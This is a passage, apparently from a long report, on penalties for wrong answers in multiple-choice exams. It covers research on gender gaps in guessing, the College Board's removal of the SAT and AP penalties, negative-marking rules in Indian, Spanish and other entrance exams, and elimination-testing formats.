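The height of the spikes also depends on ability, since strong students are unsure less often. To separate ability from caution, Akyol and colleagues modelled how a student reads a question. Each option gives the student an impression of how right it looks, x, and the student converts these impressions into probabilities. The chance of option i being right is

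xᵢ^γ / (x₁^γ + x₂^γ + x₃^γ + x₄^γ + x₅^γ)

where γ is larger for abler students. Suppose one option looks twice as right as each of the other four. A student with a γ of 1 gives it a 33 percent chance of being right, and one with a γ of 2, which is about the median, gives it 50 percent. The student answers if the best option's chance is above a personal cutoff. For someone who cares only about the average score the cutoff is 20 percent, the break-even probability for this exam.

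Small changes in the cutoff have a large effect on the spikes. In a simulation of a median student, nearly all the marks fell on the spikes at a cutoff of 22.5 percent, but the spikes almost vanished at 30 percent. The researchers looked for the cutoffs and abilities that best reproduced the spikes, average, spread and correlation of the real marks.

They estimated separate cutoffs for women and men at different levels of predicted score. They predicted scores from school grades, family background and preparation, because grouping students by their actual exam scores would have mixed cautious students with weaker ones.

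Women had higher cutoffs than men in every group except the lowest and the highest, where the difference was not statistically significant. Students of both sexes gambled more if their predicted score was below 120, the minimum for applying to a four-year degree. Theory predicts this, because people who expect to miss a threshold have less to lose.

But the cutoffs were close, at about 26 percent for a typical woman and 25 percent for a typical man. The two behave differently only on questions where the best option's chance of being correct falls between those figures. Answering such a question gains about 0.07 marks on average, so skipping a few lowers a score only slightly.

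Akyol and colleagues then simulated the exam with no penalty and every candidate answering every question. Women were 44.1 percent of the candidates and 39.9 percent of the top 5 percent. Without the penalty, their share of the top 5 percent rose to 40.2 percent, closing 0.3 percentage points of a 4.2-point shortfall. In the top 20 percent, their share changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Overall, the researchers attribute about a tenth of the gender gap to differences in attitudes to risk.

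Caution also makes scores less variable, so fewer women score at the very top or the very bottom, which averages don't show. Akyol and colleagues call the effect on places at the best universities "not trivial", but they consider it small enough to justify keeping a penalty. In their simulations, a full-mark penalty with 27 questions per test selected students about as well as the existing penalty did with 45.

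Their estimate assumes that students judge their own chances correctly, so a woman who underestimates hers would appear averse to risk. It also assumes that all questions are equally difficult and that nobody skips for lack of time. Using a mock exam with answers to individual questions, the researchers found that assuming equal difficulty inflates the variance of a median student's score by 9 percent.

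### A gap among students who specialize in science and mathematics

A larger problem is that the 0.3-point estimate comes from social science students, who may be the wrong group in which to look for a gap. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess on High-Stakes Standardized Tests*, Atwater and Saygin (2020) found a significant difference in omissions only among students in the quantitative track, who specialize in science and mathematics.

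They used a random sample of 10,000 applicants from 2008 and limited the analysis to people taking the exam for the first time. Their data included the number of right and wrong answers in each section, from which they calculated

skipped / (skipped + wrong)

as a measure of unwillingness to guess. Simply counting blanks would have been misleading, because people who know less have more questions to skip.

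The measure assumes that everyone who guesses is equally likely to be right. Suppose two students are each unsure of 10 questions, skip 4 and guess on 6. One gets a single guess right, so the measure is 4/(4 + 5), or 0.44, while the other gets three right, which gives 4/(4 + 3), or 0.57. Yet both were equally willing to guess. Atwater and Saygin acknowledge that if women guess better than men, they would wrongly appear more cautious.

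Within the quantitative track, women skipped more questions than men in mathematics, science and social science. The gap was larger on harder questions, and it remained in the advanced mathematics section after the researchers accounted for skipping in the easier one. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, the published version of the study, reports that men skipped more in literature.

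General risk aversion does not explain this pattern well. Someone who dislikes risking marks should be more careful where the marks count for more. For these students, science counted for much more than social science, but the gender gap was about the same size in both. Risk aversion also does not explain why women were bolder than men in literature.

Self-assessment is a better explanation, at least in part. Among applicants with the same number of right answers, men were more likely to call themselves good at mathematics, science and social science, and women were more likely to call themselves good at literature. The gaps in guessing shrank when Atwater and Saygin controlled for these opinions. But applicants who thought they were good at mathematics guessed less than others in every subject except literature, so confidence does not simply make people guess more.

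The two Turkish studies disagree less than they appear to. Akyol and colleagues had around 40,000 students from the social science track alone, enough to detect a difference of one percentage point in cutoffs. A difference that small could easily go undetected in the other study's sample of 10,000, which was spread over all tracks.

They differ more on mathematics. Akyol and colleagues left it out because they think students either can solve a problem or have no idea, so attitudes to risk hardly matter. Atwater and Saygin found the largest gap there. If students have no partial knowledge in mathematics, the extra questions women leave blank don't lower their scores on average. But if students have some, the penalty may lower the scores of women in the quantitative track by more than the estimated 0.3 points. Even small losses matter in such a competitive exam. In 2008, one point at the 95th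 percentile moved an applicant 1,689 places in the ranking.

### The estimate of 40 percent for the SAT

Tannenbaum (2012) reached a much higher figure for the American SAT, attributing 40 percent of the gender difference in multiple-choice performance to women's greater risk aversion. Unlike the Turkish researchers, Tannenbaum had a record of each student's answer to each question.

The method compared SAT questions with different numbers of options, because under formula scoring, questions with fewer options had a larger penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty was larger, students skipped more questions, and the answers they did give were more often right. Women skipped more than men at any given penalty and reacted more strongly to an increase.

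Akyol and colleagues call Tannenbaum's paper "closely related but flawed". Tannenbaum assumed that changing the number of options affects students of all abilities equally, and used this assumption to turn their reactions into a measure of risk aversion. Akyol and colleagues argue that the change affects weaker students more, because stronger students can usually tell which answer is right and have fewer doubtful questions to skip. Because women's ability on the SAT appeared slightly lower on average, the method would count some of the effect of ability as risk aversion.

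To test Tannenbaum's method, they simulated two groups with different abilities but identical attitudes to risk. The method indicated a difference in risk aversion that did not exist. The estimate of 40 percent is therefore unreliable, but the simulation does not show how far off it is. The Turkish estimate of a tenth cannot replace it, because it concerns a different exam and measures women's share of top places rather than the difference in performance.

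Angoff found that bolder SAT candidates scored almost no higher than others of similar ability, which also makes a large effect less likely but does not rule one out.

### Israel, Finland, Spain and Brazil

Women also leave more questions blank than men on exams in Israel and Brazil. Akyol and colleagues cite Ben-Shakhar and Sinai (1991), who found this on two Israeli tests, the Hadassah and the PET. Varella Luna de Morais (2023), in *Gender and Risk Aversion in Competitive Settings*, found it on the Brazilian exam for graduate study in economics, which deducts marks for wrong answers.

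Pekkarinen (2015) found that men were more willing to guess in Finnish university entrance exams, where the penalty was harsher than in Turkey. Akyol and colleagues object to the Rasch model that Pekkarinen used to estimate ability, because its standard form counts only right answers and so treats a skipped question as a failure. Suppose one student answers 20 questions on an 80-question test and gets 10 right, while another answers 40 and gets 20 right. Both are right on half the questions they answer, but the model rates the second as twice as likely to answer a question correctly.

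Akyol and colleagues calculate that under the Finnish scoring rule, men would get about 5 percent more right answers than women of the same median ability, just because they skip fewer questions. A researcher who relies on the Rasch model would mistake this for a difference in knowledge. Among women and men with equal Rasch scores, the women would then be abler, so comparing the two groups would make the penalty look less harmful than it was.

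On the Spanish exam for medical graduates, the extra questions that women leave blank probably do not affect who comes top. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) found that the gap between women and men was widest among the best performers, but these candidates left very few questions blank. Most of the women who could answer more questions would therefore be further down the ranking.

This is the reverse of what happened in Chile, where women near the top gained most. The difference may be due to how hard each exam was for its best candidates. Candidates who can answer almost everything with confidence face few close decisions about whether to risk a penalty. The penalty affects the best candidates most when even they are often unsure, as strong pupils in the Madrid mathematics contest seem to have been.

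How many questions women skip may also depend on the stakes and on who else is competing. The International Economic Association's *Gender and task rewards in exams* reports that women omitted more questions in the subjects that counted most for their application, by 13 percent of the average number. The extra omissions were in male-dominated subjects such as physics and mathematics, while men were more inclined to answer and get the question wrong. *Do Women Fare Worse When Men Are Around?* (Gomez-Ruiz, Cervini-Plá and Ramos, 2024) found that women taking the entrance exam for a coding course in Uruguay attempted more questions when they were not competing against men, a difference that a fixed dislike of risk would not explain.

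### Income, ethnicity and migration

Research on skipped questions in admission exams has mostly compared women and men, and there is much less evidence about poorer students, ethnic minorities or migrants. Akyol and colleagues had data on family income and parents' education but used it to predict scores, not to compare how cautious richer and poorer students were.

Chile's results by type of school offer at most weak evidence about the effect of the penalty for wrong answers. AACRAO's *Zooming in on 20 years of university selection* describes an analysis of admission tests from 2004 to 2025, in which private school students stayed ahead throughout and public schools made only modest progress. Ending the penalty in 2014 did not close the gap. But the analysis looked at scores and not at skipped questions, so the penalty may still have contributed a little to the gap before then.

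Removing a penalty could hurt students whose schools do not prepare them for the exam. If they still leave questions blank when they have no idea of the answer, they fall behind candidates who guess. The reform therefore makes it more important that every candidate knows to answer every question.

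## Why the College Board dropped the penalty from the AP exams and the SAT

The College Board, the American non-profit that owns the SAT, adopted formula scoring partly to protect students who were reluctant to guess. About sixty years later, when critics were saying that the penalty hurt those students, it announced that the SAT would stop penalizing wrong answers.

### How the SAT came to subtract wrong answers

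The first SAT, in 1926, had 315 mostly multiple-choice questions and lasted 97 minutes (Harvard Gazette, 2026), or about 18 seconds per question. *The College Board Admissions Testing Program* (Angoff, 1971), a technical report that ETS prepared for the Board, dates the start of formula scoring to December 1953.

Under number-right scoring, a student's best strategy is to answer every question. Some people thought it educationally unsound, or even immoral, to tell students to guess at questions they knew nothing about. But if the instructions didn't mention guessing, bolder students would guess anyway and score higher. Because college places were at stake, the Board would not accept even a small advantage of this kind.

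The Board relied on research by two ETS psychologists, who had tested different instructions on 801 first-year students at Annapolis, the US naval academy. *Effects of Directions Regarding Guessing on Item Statistics* (Miller and Swineford, 1952) describes a vocabulary test of 100 words, ten of them made up, so any answer to those ten had to be a guess. The psychologists told a third of the students nothing about guessing, warned a third against it and encouraged the rest. According to Angoff, they concluded in 1953 that formula scoring was the better way to deal with guessing, even when students were given the instructions for a number-right test.

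There was less evidence that the penalty would make scores more valid. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, an ETS review from the year before the change, called the effect of guessing instructions on validity "indeterminate". The Board's main argument was about fairness.

By 1971 every SAT question had five options, and each wrong answer lost a quarter of a mark. The test booklet warned that mere guessing was unlikely to raise a score much and would take time, but encouraged students to answer if they could eliminate an option. Later advice was less encouraging. *Revising the SAT To Make It Even Worse* (Loewen, 2014) quotes an official guide that recommended such guesses only "as a last resort" and said that they "may" help. A guess after eliminating one option gains a sixteenth of a mark on average. SAS's *Why it's okay to guess on the SAT test* (2013)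 shows that the website for the PSAT, the practice version of the exam, listed the marks for right, wrong and blank answers in 2013.

### The AP exams change first

Advanced Placement (AP) exams test high school students on college-level courses. Until 2010, they took off a third of a mark for a wrong answer to a four-option question and a quarter for a five-option one (*College Board Eliminates Guessing Penalty for AP's*, 2010). In a letter, the College Board told its consultants that it was ending the penalty. *Breaking news* (2010), a physics teacher's blog post, reported the letter on 2 June 2010. The Board told AP teachers on 16 August (Nicholson, *College Board changes scoring of AP exams*, 2010). The change first applied to the May 2011 exams, as a replacement scoring worksheet confirms (College Board, 2010).

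In a notice preserved by Diamond Bar High School as *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, the College Board said it was dropping the penalty because number-right scoring would make it easier to keep different versions of an AP exam comparable in difficulty. It said it needed more versions because more students were taking the exams around the world. Presumably it helps that each question then has two outcomes to analyse instead of three. The Board added that the exams would be no easier or harder, because it set the marks needed for each grade by testing college students on AP questions.

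The Board also said that research had confirmed both scoring methods as valid, but it did not name any study. It may have meant the 1981 experiment by Angoff and Schrader, who concluded that an exam could change its instructions without serious concern that its scores would no longer mean the same thing. This supports the Board's claim about comparability, but the experiment included no AP exams, and its finding about average scores does not show whether the penalty hurt particular students.

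A teacher gave a different reason for the AP change in *AP promotes answering all wrong answers no longer penalized on AP tests* (2010), an article in the school newspaper The Oracle. The teacher said people at an AP conference had found that the penalty lowered girls' grades because girls skipped more questions. That would fit many of the experiments on omissions, but the account is second-hand, and the Board's notice does not mention gender.

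### The SAT follows in 2016

David Coleman, the College Board's president, announced the end of the SAT penalty on 5 March 2014 as part of a redesign of the whole exam, but the new exam did not begin until March 2016. Some papers date the reform to 2014, probably because the news came out then. Brown (2014), in *College Board redesigns the SAT*, reported on the day of the announcement that the changes would take effect in 2016. The Board's original plan to introduce the new exam in spring 2015 adds to the confusion, and Loewen gives both 2015 and 2016 in a single article. The date matters to anyone using SAT data, because students who took the exam in the two years after the announcement still lost marks for errors.

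*SAT Makeover Aims to Better Reflect Classroom Learning* (Adams, 2014) reports that Coleman called the end of the penalty perhaps the most important change for students. The aim was to take some of the strategy out of the exam. Coleman said that many families found admission tests mysterious, and that the tests caused unproductive anxiety and had become surrounded by costly preparation. This argument for simplicity differed from the Board's explanation of the AP change four years earlier.

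Critics suspected a commercial motive. The rival ACT had never had a penalty, and it had recently overtaken the SAT, with 1.8 million test takers in the class of 2013 to the SAT's 1.7 million. Between 2006 and 2013, the number of SAT takers fell by more than half in Michigan and by 46 percent in Illinois, according to *Washington Post* figures cited by Loewen. Joseph Soares, a sociologist who studies admission tests, told Adams that the redesign was a public relations move against the ACT and against colleges that no longer required either exam.

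The redesign did make the two exams more alike. Seppy Basili of the test-preparation company Kaplan said in The Christian Science Monitor's *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT* that the ACT had done "all" of these things for decades. The Board later used the scoring rule in its marketing. Its *One Year Since First Administration in March 2016* (2017) lists "No penalty for guessing" among the reasons students preferred the new SAT, along with 43 percent more time per question than the ACT.

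Competition from the ACT probably influenced the SAT decision, but it doesn't explain the AP change well, since the ACT was not a rival to the AP exams. Once the Board had dropped the penalty from the AP exams, keeping it on the SAT would have been hard to justify, as *College Board Eliminates Guessing Penalty for AP's* predicted in 2010. The commercial motive is also hard to separate from the stated one, because if students found the penalty confusing, the Board had a reason to simplify the exam and students had a reason to choose the ACT.

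### Did the old rule make the exam harder to play?

In the *New York Times Magazine*, Todd Balf wrote that the penalty had forced students into a "time-consuming risk analysis" of which questions to answer. The blogger Mark Palko replied that the strategy was simply to give your best guess on every question you read. He argued that dropping the penalty makes strategy more complicated for students short of time, because they must now stop work just before the end to fill in the remaining answers at random. The statistician Andrew Gelman took Palko's side in *Creating a Lenin-style democracy* (2014).

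Loewen, a critic of the SAT, illustrated this with two imaginary students taking a test of 100 five-option questions. Ernie answers at random without reading the questions and gets about 20 right. Suzie works slowly and answers only 15 questions, all correctly. Under the old rule, Ernie scores about 0 and Suzie scores 15. Under the new one, Ernie beats Suzie by about 5 marks, unless she also fills in the rest at random.

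Loewen expected the change to hurt black, female, rural and poor students, who were less likely to have had coaching and, in Loewen's view, less willing to guess blindly. As evidence, Loewen cited ACT results from Mississippi in the 1980s, when 13 percent of black students and 7 percent of white students scored below the level expected from random guessing. Loewen took this to mean that they had left blanks. Many may have, but nearly half of students who guessed every answer would also score below that level through bad luck, so the figures don't show how many students failed to guess.

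A mathematics teacher who blogged about the change at first had a similar objection and wrote an essay calling the new rule less fair. The teacher then learned that the typical SAT student left only about one question in 25 blank, and decided to defend the change. If students answer nearly everything anyway, the penalty does little except confuse them.

This is a good argument about the typical student. But an average of one blank in 25 questions could come from a small group of students who leave many blank, and those students lose the most under the new rule if nobody persuades them to guess.

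### How much noise does guessing add?

Walt Hickey of the news site FiveThirtyEight made a different objection, which EdSurge quotes: "By encouraging guessing, the College Board is introducing statistical noise to the scores."

Questions on the redesigned SAT have four options, so a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark on average, with a variance of 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. Luck on n blind guesses therefore typically moves a score up or down by

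√(3n/16)

marks. To convert marks into SAT points, one can use the mathematics figures in Applerouth's *The new SAT curve*, from a test-preparation company. A student needed 26 right answers out of 58 for a score of 500 and 38 for a score of 600, so each mark was worth about 8 points. The last column of the table assumes that a section score already had a typical error of 30 points from other causes.

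| Blind guesses in place of blanks | Average gain (points) | Typical luck (points) | Typical error, up from 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 30.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 31.1 |
| 10 | 21 | 11 | 32.1 |
| 20 | 42 | 16 | 34.1 |

Hickey was right that guessing adds noise, but it adds little. A student who used to leave one question in 25 blank would now guess on two or three in this section, which hardly changes the typical error. Even ten guesses would increase that error by only 7 percent.

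Howard Wainer, a statistician who had worked at ETS for 21 years, reached a similar conclusion without a calculation. In his *Chance* magazine column *Musing About Changes in the SAT*, he recalled that formula scores and number-right scores correlate almost perfectly, and he expected dropping the penalty to make scores only "a little less accurate". But he saw no good argument for encouraging random guesses, and wondered whether the College Board had included the change to distract attention from its reversal on the compulsory essay.

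The table also shows that a student who leaves 20 questions blank ends up about 42 points behind an equally able student who fills them in at random, while luck typically moves the guesser's score by only 16 points. Under the old rule, their average scores would have been equal. So for students who run out of time, Loewen's objection is more serious than Hickey's.

In *a better way to fill in those missing bubbles* (2026), Gelman proposed a way to meet both objections, which was to give a quarter of a mark for each blank, matching the average gain from a blind guess. Readers pointed out that the old SAT had five options, not four as Gelman had written, but a quarter is right for the exam as redesigned in 2016. Slow students would no longer need to fill in answers at the last moment, and the noise from those guesses would disappear. The proposal would also bring back the old problem with caution,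 since girls in the Madrid mathematics contest left more blanks than boys when each blank earned the equivalent credit.

### Why SAT scores cannot settle the argument

Comparing SAT scores from before and after March 2016 would not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty, because the College Board made many other changes to the test at the same time. It cut the number of answer options from five to four, made the essay optional, replaced obscure vocabulary, narrowed the range of mathematics and banned calculators from part of the exam. It also replaced the 2400-point scale with a 1600-point one.

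Reducing the answer options from five to four raised the chance that a blind guess succeeds from 20 to 25 percent. Under formula scoring, it would also raise the variance from each blind guess from 1/4 to 1/3 of a mark squared, so luck would have mattered more even if the Board had kept a penalty. The meaning of low scores also changed. Applerouth counted 48 multiple-choice questions in the new mathematics section, so a student who guessed blindly on all of them would get 12 right on average, only 3 fewer than a score of 400 requires.

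If the penalty had been holding women back and nothing else had changed, their share of the top scores should have risen after it was removed. Their share fell, according to *The Disadvantaging of Female Testers*, an analysis by Compass Prep, another test-preparation company. Compass Prep also criticized the Board for not publishing its own findings on the question. The fall does not show that removing the penalty hurt women, because the new scale also raised mathematics from a third of the total score to half, which could have favoured men whatever the scoring rule.

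Students' opinions do not isolate the effect either, because students were judging the whole exam. The College Board surveyed 94,362 students who took the new exam in autumn 2016, and 59 percent of those who had also taken the old one found the new one easier. Chile's reform is easier to evaluate, even though it came with a revised curriculum.

The AP exams might offer a better before-and-after comparison than the SAT, because their penalty ended in May 2011, before the first redesigned AP courses began in the 2011–12 school year. Grades alone would be of little use, because the Board set the grade boundaries to keep standards constant. But records of individual answers from 2010 and 2011 could show who stopped leaving blanks and how often their extra answers were right.

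## Negative marking in entrance and medical exams around the world

The College Board and Chile gave up penalties for wrong answers, but other large exams kept them. India penalizes wrong answers in the exams that select doctors, engineers and senior civil servants, and Spain does so in the exam that selects medical graduates for specialist training. The table compares ten scoring rules, some from exams already discussed. The last column shows the average gain from guessing blindly instead of leaving a question unanswered, as a percentage of the marks for a right answer.

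| Exam | Options | Right / wrong / blank | Break-even probability | Average gain from a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEET UG, India (2026) | 4 | +4 / −1 / 0 | 20% | +6% |
| JEE Main, India, multiple-choice questions (2026) | 4 | +4 / −1 / 0 | 20% | +6% |
| JEE Main, India, numerical questions (2026) | None | +4 / −1 / 0 | 20% | About −25% |
| UPSC preliminary exam, India (2026) | 4 | +2 / −⅔ / 0 | 25% | 0 |
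| MIR, Spain (2014) | 5 | +1 / −⅓ / 0 | 25% | −7% |
| MIR, Spain (from 2015) | 4 | +1 / −⅓ / 0 | 25% | 0 |
| ÖSS, Turkey (2002) | 5 | +1 / −¼ / 0 | 20% | 0 |
| PSU, Chile (until 2013) | 5 | +1 / −¼ / 0 | 20% | 0 |
| SAT, United States (since 2016) | 4 | +1 / 0 / 0 | 0% | +25% |
| Madrid mathematics contest, second part (2016–2018) | 5 | +5 / 0 / +1 | 20% | 0 |

The National Testing Agency (NTA) runs India's entrance exams for medicine (NEET UG) and engineering (JEE Main). The marks in the table come from its *Information Bulletin NEET (UG)-2026* (2026) and, for JEE Main, its *Information Bulletin* (2025). The UPSC exam is the first stage in selecting senior civil servants. According to the news channel NDTV, its General Studies paper has 100 questions worth two marks each, and a wrong answer loses a third of a question's marks. Turkey's current entrance exam, the YKS, has five options per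 question, as the ÖSS did in 2002, according to ÖSYM (2026), the agency that runs it. The classical penalty there is therefore still a quarter of a mark.

The highest break-even probability under these ten rules is 25 percent, so a candidate who is 30 percent sure of an answer should give it in every case. Each penalty is either the classical one or close to it.

National tradition may matter more than the number of candidates or competition for places in determining which exams have a penalty. All three Indian exams deduct marks, although they select people for very different careers. The number of candidates does not explain the difference. NEET UG had nearly 2.3 million registered candidates in 2026, according to India's Ministry of Education (2026), but the SAT also had about 1.7 million test takers a year when it dropped its penalty. Competition for places does not explain it either,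 since Chile's exam also decided who got into university.

Most of the changes with known dates made the rules milder. The AP exams, the economics department in Johannesburg, Chile and the SAT all dropped their penalties between 2011 and 2016, and Spain's MIR reduced the expected loss from blind guessing in 2015. Most of these exams attracted attention from researchers or reporters, so they may not be typical of exams worldwide. Few of the changes were properly evaluated, and even in Chile and Johannesburg other things changed at the same time.

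### A penalty too weak to stop guessing

NEET UG gives candidates 180 minutes for 180 questions. A candidate who is running out of time with 40 questions unread gains nothing by leaving them blank. Guessing at random on all 40 gives about 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which adds 40 marks and removes 30, for a gain of 10. A candidate who guesses this way has a 70 percent chance of gaining marks, a 12 percent chance of breaking even and an 18 percent chance of losing marks.

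A penalty of 1⅓ marks, or three marks for a right answer instead of four, would have made the guesses worth nothing on average. The NTA made neither change, and NDTV reported that it kept the same marks for a repeat of the exam in June 2026.

With so many candidates, 10 marks out of 720 can change a ranking considerably. NEET UG has about 900 possible total scores. If 2.3 million candidates were spread evenly over them, about 2,500 would share each score, and 10 marks would move a candidate about 25,000 places. Real scores bunch together, so the change in rank would be larger where many candidates have similar scores and smaller near the top.

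Unlike formula scoring, NEET's rule gives a blind guess an average gain of a quarter of a mark. The deduction for wrong answers may still scare candidates into leaving the question blank. To a candidate who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the same guess feels like an average loss of half a mark. The rule can therefore reward bold candidates for luck without persuading cautious ones to guess.

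The mild penalty has an advantage when candidates have partial knowledge. A candidate who can eliminate one option out of four gains two-thirds of a mark on average by answering. If that candidate weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, answering and leaving a blank are equally attractive. Under the classical penalty, the same person would prefer the blank and get no credit for that partial knowledge. If most candidates are loss-averse, scores under NEET's rule may therefore reflect more of what they know than scores under formula scoring would.

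The treatment of faulty questions adds another small reason to answer. If all four options turn out to be correct, the NTA gives four marks to everyone who attempted the question and none to those who left it blank. If two options are correct, a blind guess has a 50 percent chance of success and gains 1.5 marks on average. (When the NTA drops a question altogether, every candidate receives the four marks.)

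JEE Main has the same deduction, but its effect on blind guessing differs between the exam's two kinds of question. *NTA Releases JEE Main 2026 Session 2 Section-Wise Rules & Marking Scheme* (Yadav, 2026) lists 20 multiple-choice questions with four options each in each of the three subjects, plus five questions where candidates must type in a whole number. The penalty is too weak to deter blind guessing on the multiple-choice questions. It does deter it on the whole-number questions, where a random entry loses 0.95 marks on average if 100 numbers are equally plausible.

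Few candidates would gain marks from blind guesses on the numerical questions even without a penalty, so the penalty mainly affects candidates who have worked out an answer but doubt it. Someone who is 30 percent sure of an answer still gains half a mark on average by entering it, while someone who is 10 percent sure loses half a mark.

JEE Main also has a tie-break that favours candidates with fewer wrong answers relative to right ones, but it does little to discourage guessing. The NTA applies it only when candidates with the same total also have equal scores in mathematics and physics. Under that condition, a candidate with 40 right answers and none wrong would rank above one with 43 right and 12 wrong, since both score 160 marks. But a candidate who knows 40 answers and guesses blindly on another 20 multiple-choice questions will score an average of 5 marks more than if they had left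 those questions blank.

### Raising the pass mark instead

Course exams can correct for guessing by raising the pass mark instead of deducting marks, a method that the University of Antwerp's guide says Ghent University uses. To pass a test of 40 four-option questions, a student needs the 10 right answers that blind guessing would give on average, plus half of the remaining 30, for a total of 25. The equivalent pass mark with formula scoring is 20.

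Ghent announced the end of negative marking in 2013. According to the guide, critics in Flanders mainly objected that the penalty disadvantaged students who were reluctant to take risks. Experienced students tend to find a higher pass mark easier to understand than the penalty.

The two methods have the same effect on average for students who answer everything, but they can treat individuals very differently.

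| What the student knows | Chance of passing with formula scoring (pass mark 20) | Chance of passing with number-right scoring (pass mark 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of 20 answers, no idea about 20 | 100%, by leaving the rest blank | 59% |
| Certain of 17 answers, no idea about 23 | 20%, by guessing on all of them | 20% |
| Certain of 18 answers, down to two options on ten, no idea about 12, and too cautious to guess | 0% | 75%, because nothing deters guessing |

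Ghent's method helps the cautious student in the last row, who knows enough to pass but would leave 22 blanks under a penalty. But it harms the student in the first row, who knows exactly enough to pass and could previously have stopped there. It makes no difference to the weaker student in the middle row, who can pass only by luck under either rule.

Another Flemish university, KU Leuven, rejected Ghent's approach because it encourages students to guess even when they have no idea, and began testing a format in which students label each option "possible" or "impossible". The Antwerp guide recommends no particular method. It cites a 2013 review by Lesage, Valcke and Sabbe, who concluded that 50 years of research had not produced enough evidence to settle the matter. They thought fixing unclear questions, faulty answer keys or overly short tests could often improve an exam more than any correction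 for guessing.

In Spain, the sociologist Guinea-Martin (2023) defends the classical penalty in *Students as Rational Actors in Multiple-choice Tests*. Some Spanish teachers deduct nothing for errors, and others deduct too little or too much. In Guinea-Martin's view, too small a penalty rewards the "student-player", who tries to pass without studying, while too large a penalty deters prepared students from answering whenever they have the slightest doubt.

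Guinea-Martin describes a case from UNED, a Spanish university. A programming error had made the third option correct on every question of a sociology test. A student who had not studied chose the third option throughout the resit, where the correct answers were in random positions. The resit had 20 questions with three options each, and the student got 8 right and 12 wrong. The penalty for wrong answers lowered the student's mark from 4 out of 10 to 1. A mark of 4 would have been close enough to the pass mark of 5 for the student to consider an appeal.

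A student who guesses on every question of such a test has about a 1 in 11 chance of passing without a penalty and about a 1 in 1,100 chance with one. This is a strong argument for correcting for guessing, but negative marking is not the only way to do it. Under the penalty, a student who answers every question needs 14 right answers to reach 5 marks, so an examiner who dropped the penalty and required 14 right answers would give the guessing student the same chance of passing.

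Guinea-Martin mentions a campaign to have Spain's Constitutional Court declare penalties for wrong answers unlawful.

### Should future doctors lose marks for errors?

The Dutch radiology researchers defended formula scoring partly with an argument specific to medicine. A doctor who is confident and wrong can harm a patient, while one who admits ignorance can look up the answer or ask a colleague. A medical exam should therefore score an error below a blank, to discourage guessing.

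The penalties in actual exams are too small for this purpose. On the MIR since 2015, a candidate who is 40 percent sure of the right dose of a drug gains 0.2 marks on average by answering. If the wrong dose did nine times as much harm as the right one did good, a doctor should be more than 90 percent sure before giving it. To enforce this standard, an exam would have to deduct nine marks for an error instead of a third of a mark. One mistake would then cancel nine right answers, and small errors in how candidates judge their own certainty could largely determine their scores.

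A uniform penalty also deducts as many marks for misnaming a minor nerve as for choosing a fatal dose. An examiner worried about patient safety could deduct more for dangerous options and little or nothing for harmless ones, which would address that concern better than formula scoring does.

Protecting patients is an especially weak reason to penalize wrong answers in NEET UG. The exam tests candidates as young as 16 on physics, chemistry and biology, before they have begun to study medicine. The deduction is also the same as in the engineering exam, so it does not reflect any special danger of medical errors.

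The Dutch evidence suggests that the classical penalty can put cautious students at a disadvantage. In the 1999 Maastricht experiment, students later answered about 55 percent of their "don't know" questions correctly, so not guessing had lost them marks. A doctor who is only 55 percent sure should usually check before acting, but students who were that cautious on the exam scored lower than equally knowledgeable classmates who guessed.

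To support the argument from professional harm, researchers would need to follow candidates into clinical work. They could compare doctors with similar knowledge and see whether those who had answered wrongly on exams instead of leaving blanks later made more harmful mistakes. The Dutch studies of formula scoring compared only students' answers and test scores, so they cannot show that a penalty identifies unsafe doctors or that practising under one makes doctors safer.

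Ministerio de Sanidad's *Orden SND/854/2026, de 4 de agosto* (2026) announced Spain's next selection exams for medical graduates, for training places that begin in 2027. The same order covers pharmacists, nurses, psychologists, chemists, biologists and physicists. Leaving a question blank on such an exam has little in common with a doctor's decision to seek help, because the doctor can come back with an answer, while the candidate gives up the chance of a mark.

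Dutch medical schools replaced their formula-scored progress test with an adaptive test, which can give beginners easier questions and so reduces blind guessing without penalizing wrong answers. But students must now answer every question, so the test no longer records which of them would have admitted that they did not know.

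## Trials of formats that credit partial knowledge

An examiner cannot tell from a blank whether a candidate had no idea or was hesitating between two options. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried formats that record more of what candidates know. Depending on the format, candidates cross out the options they think are wrong, spread probabilities over all the options, or choose one answer and rate how sure they are.

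One example can illustrate all of these formats. A four-option question asks for the capital of Australia. A student is 60 percent sure that it is Canberra, gives Sydney 30 percent and Melbourne 10 percent, and has ruled out Perth. Under formula scoring, the student should choose Canberra, which earns 0.6 − 0.4/3, or about 0.47 marks, on average. Canberra is right, so the student gets the same full mark as someone who was certain.

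### Crossing out options

Coombs, Milholland and Womer proposed elimination testing in 1956. On a four-option question, candidates gain one mark for each wrong option they cross out and lose three marks if they cross out the right one. Crossing out an option that has a chance p of being right therefore earns (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, on average. That is positive when p is below 25 percent, so our student should cross out only Perth and Melbourne, which earns 2 marks out of 3.

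The original marks are generous to partial knowledge, so grades rise even though candidates know no more. A candidate who has narrowed a question to two options is certain to get two-thirds of the full mark, while guessing between them under formula scoring earns a third on average.

A later rule by Arnold and Arnold avoids this. For a question with C options, a candidate who crosses out x wrong ones and keeps the right one earns

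x/((C − x)(C − 1))

and anyone who crosses out the right option loses 1/(C − 1). With four options, the marks for crossing out one, two or three wrong ones are 1/9, 1/3 and 1. These are the average gains from guessing among the remaining options under formula scoring, so a candidate who finds those options equally likely can take the average instead of gambling.

Most candidates have a favourite option, though, and they lose marks on average if they keep others too. Suppose a candidate keeps m options, with a total probability P that the right one is among them. The expected mark is (C × P/m − 1)/(C − 1), which depends only on P/m, the average probability of the options kept. Keeping anything besides the favourite lowers that average. Our student expects 0.47 marks from keeping Canberra alone and 0.27 from keeping Canberra and Sydney. For candidates who don't mind risk, this rule is therefore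 equivalent to formula scoring. Cautious candidates can reduce their risk by keeping more options, but doing so can lower their expected mark a lot.

### Spreading probability over the options

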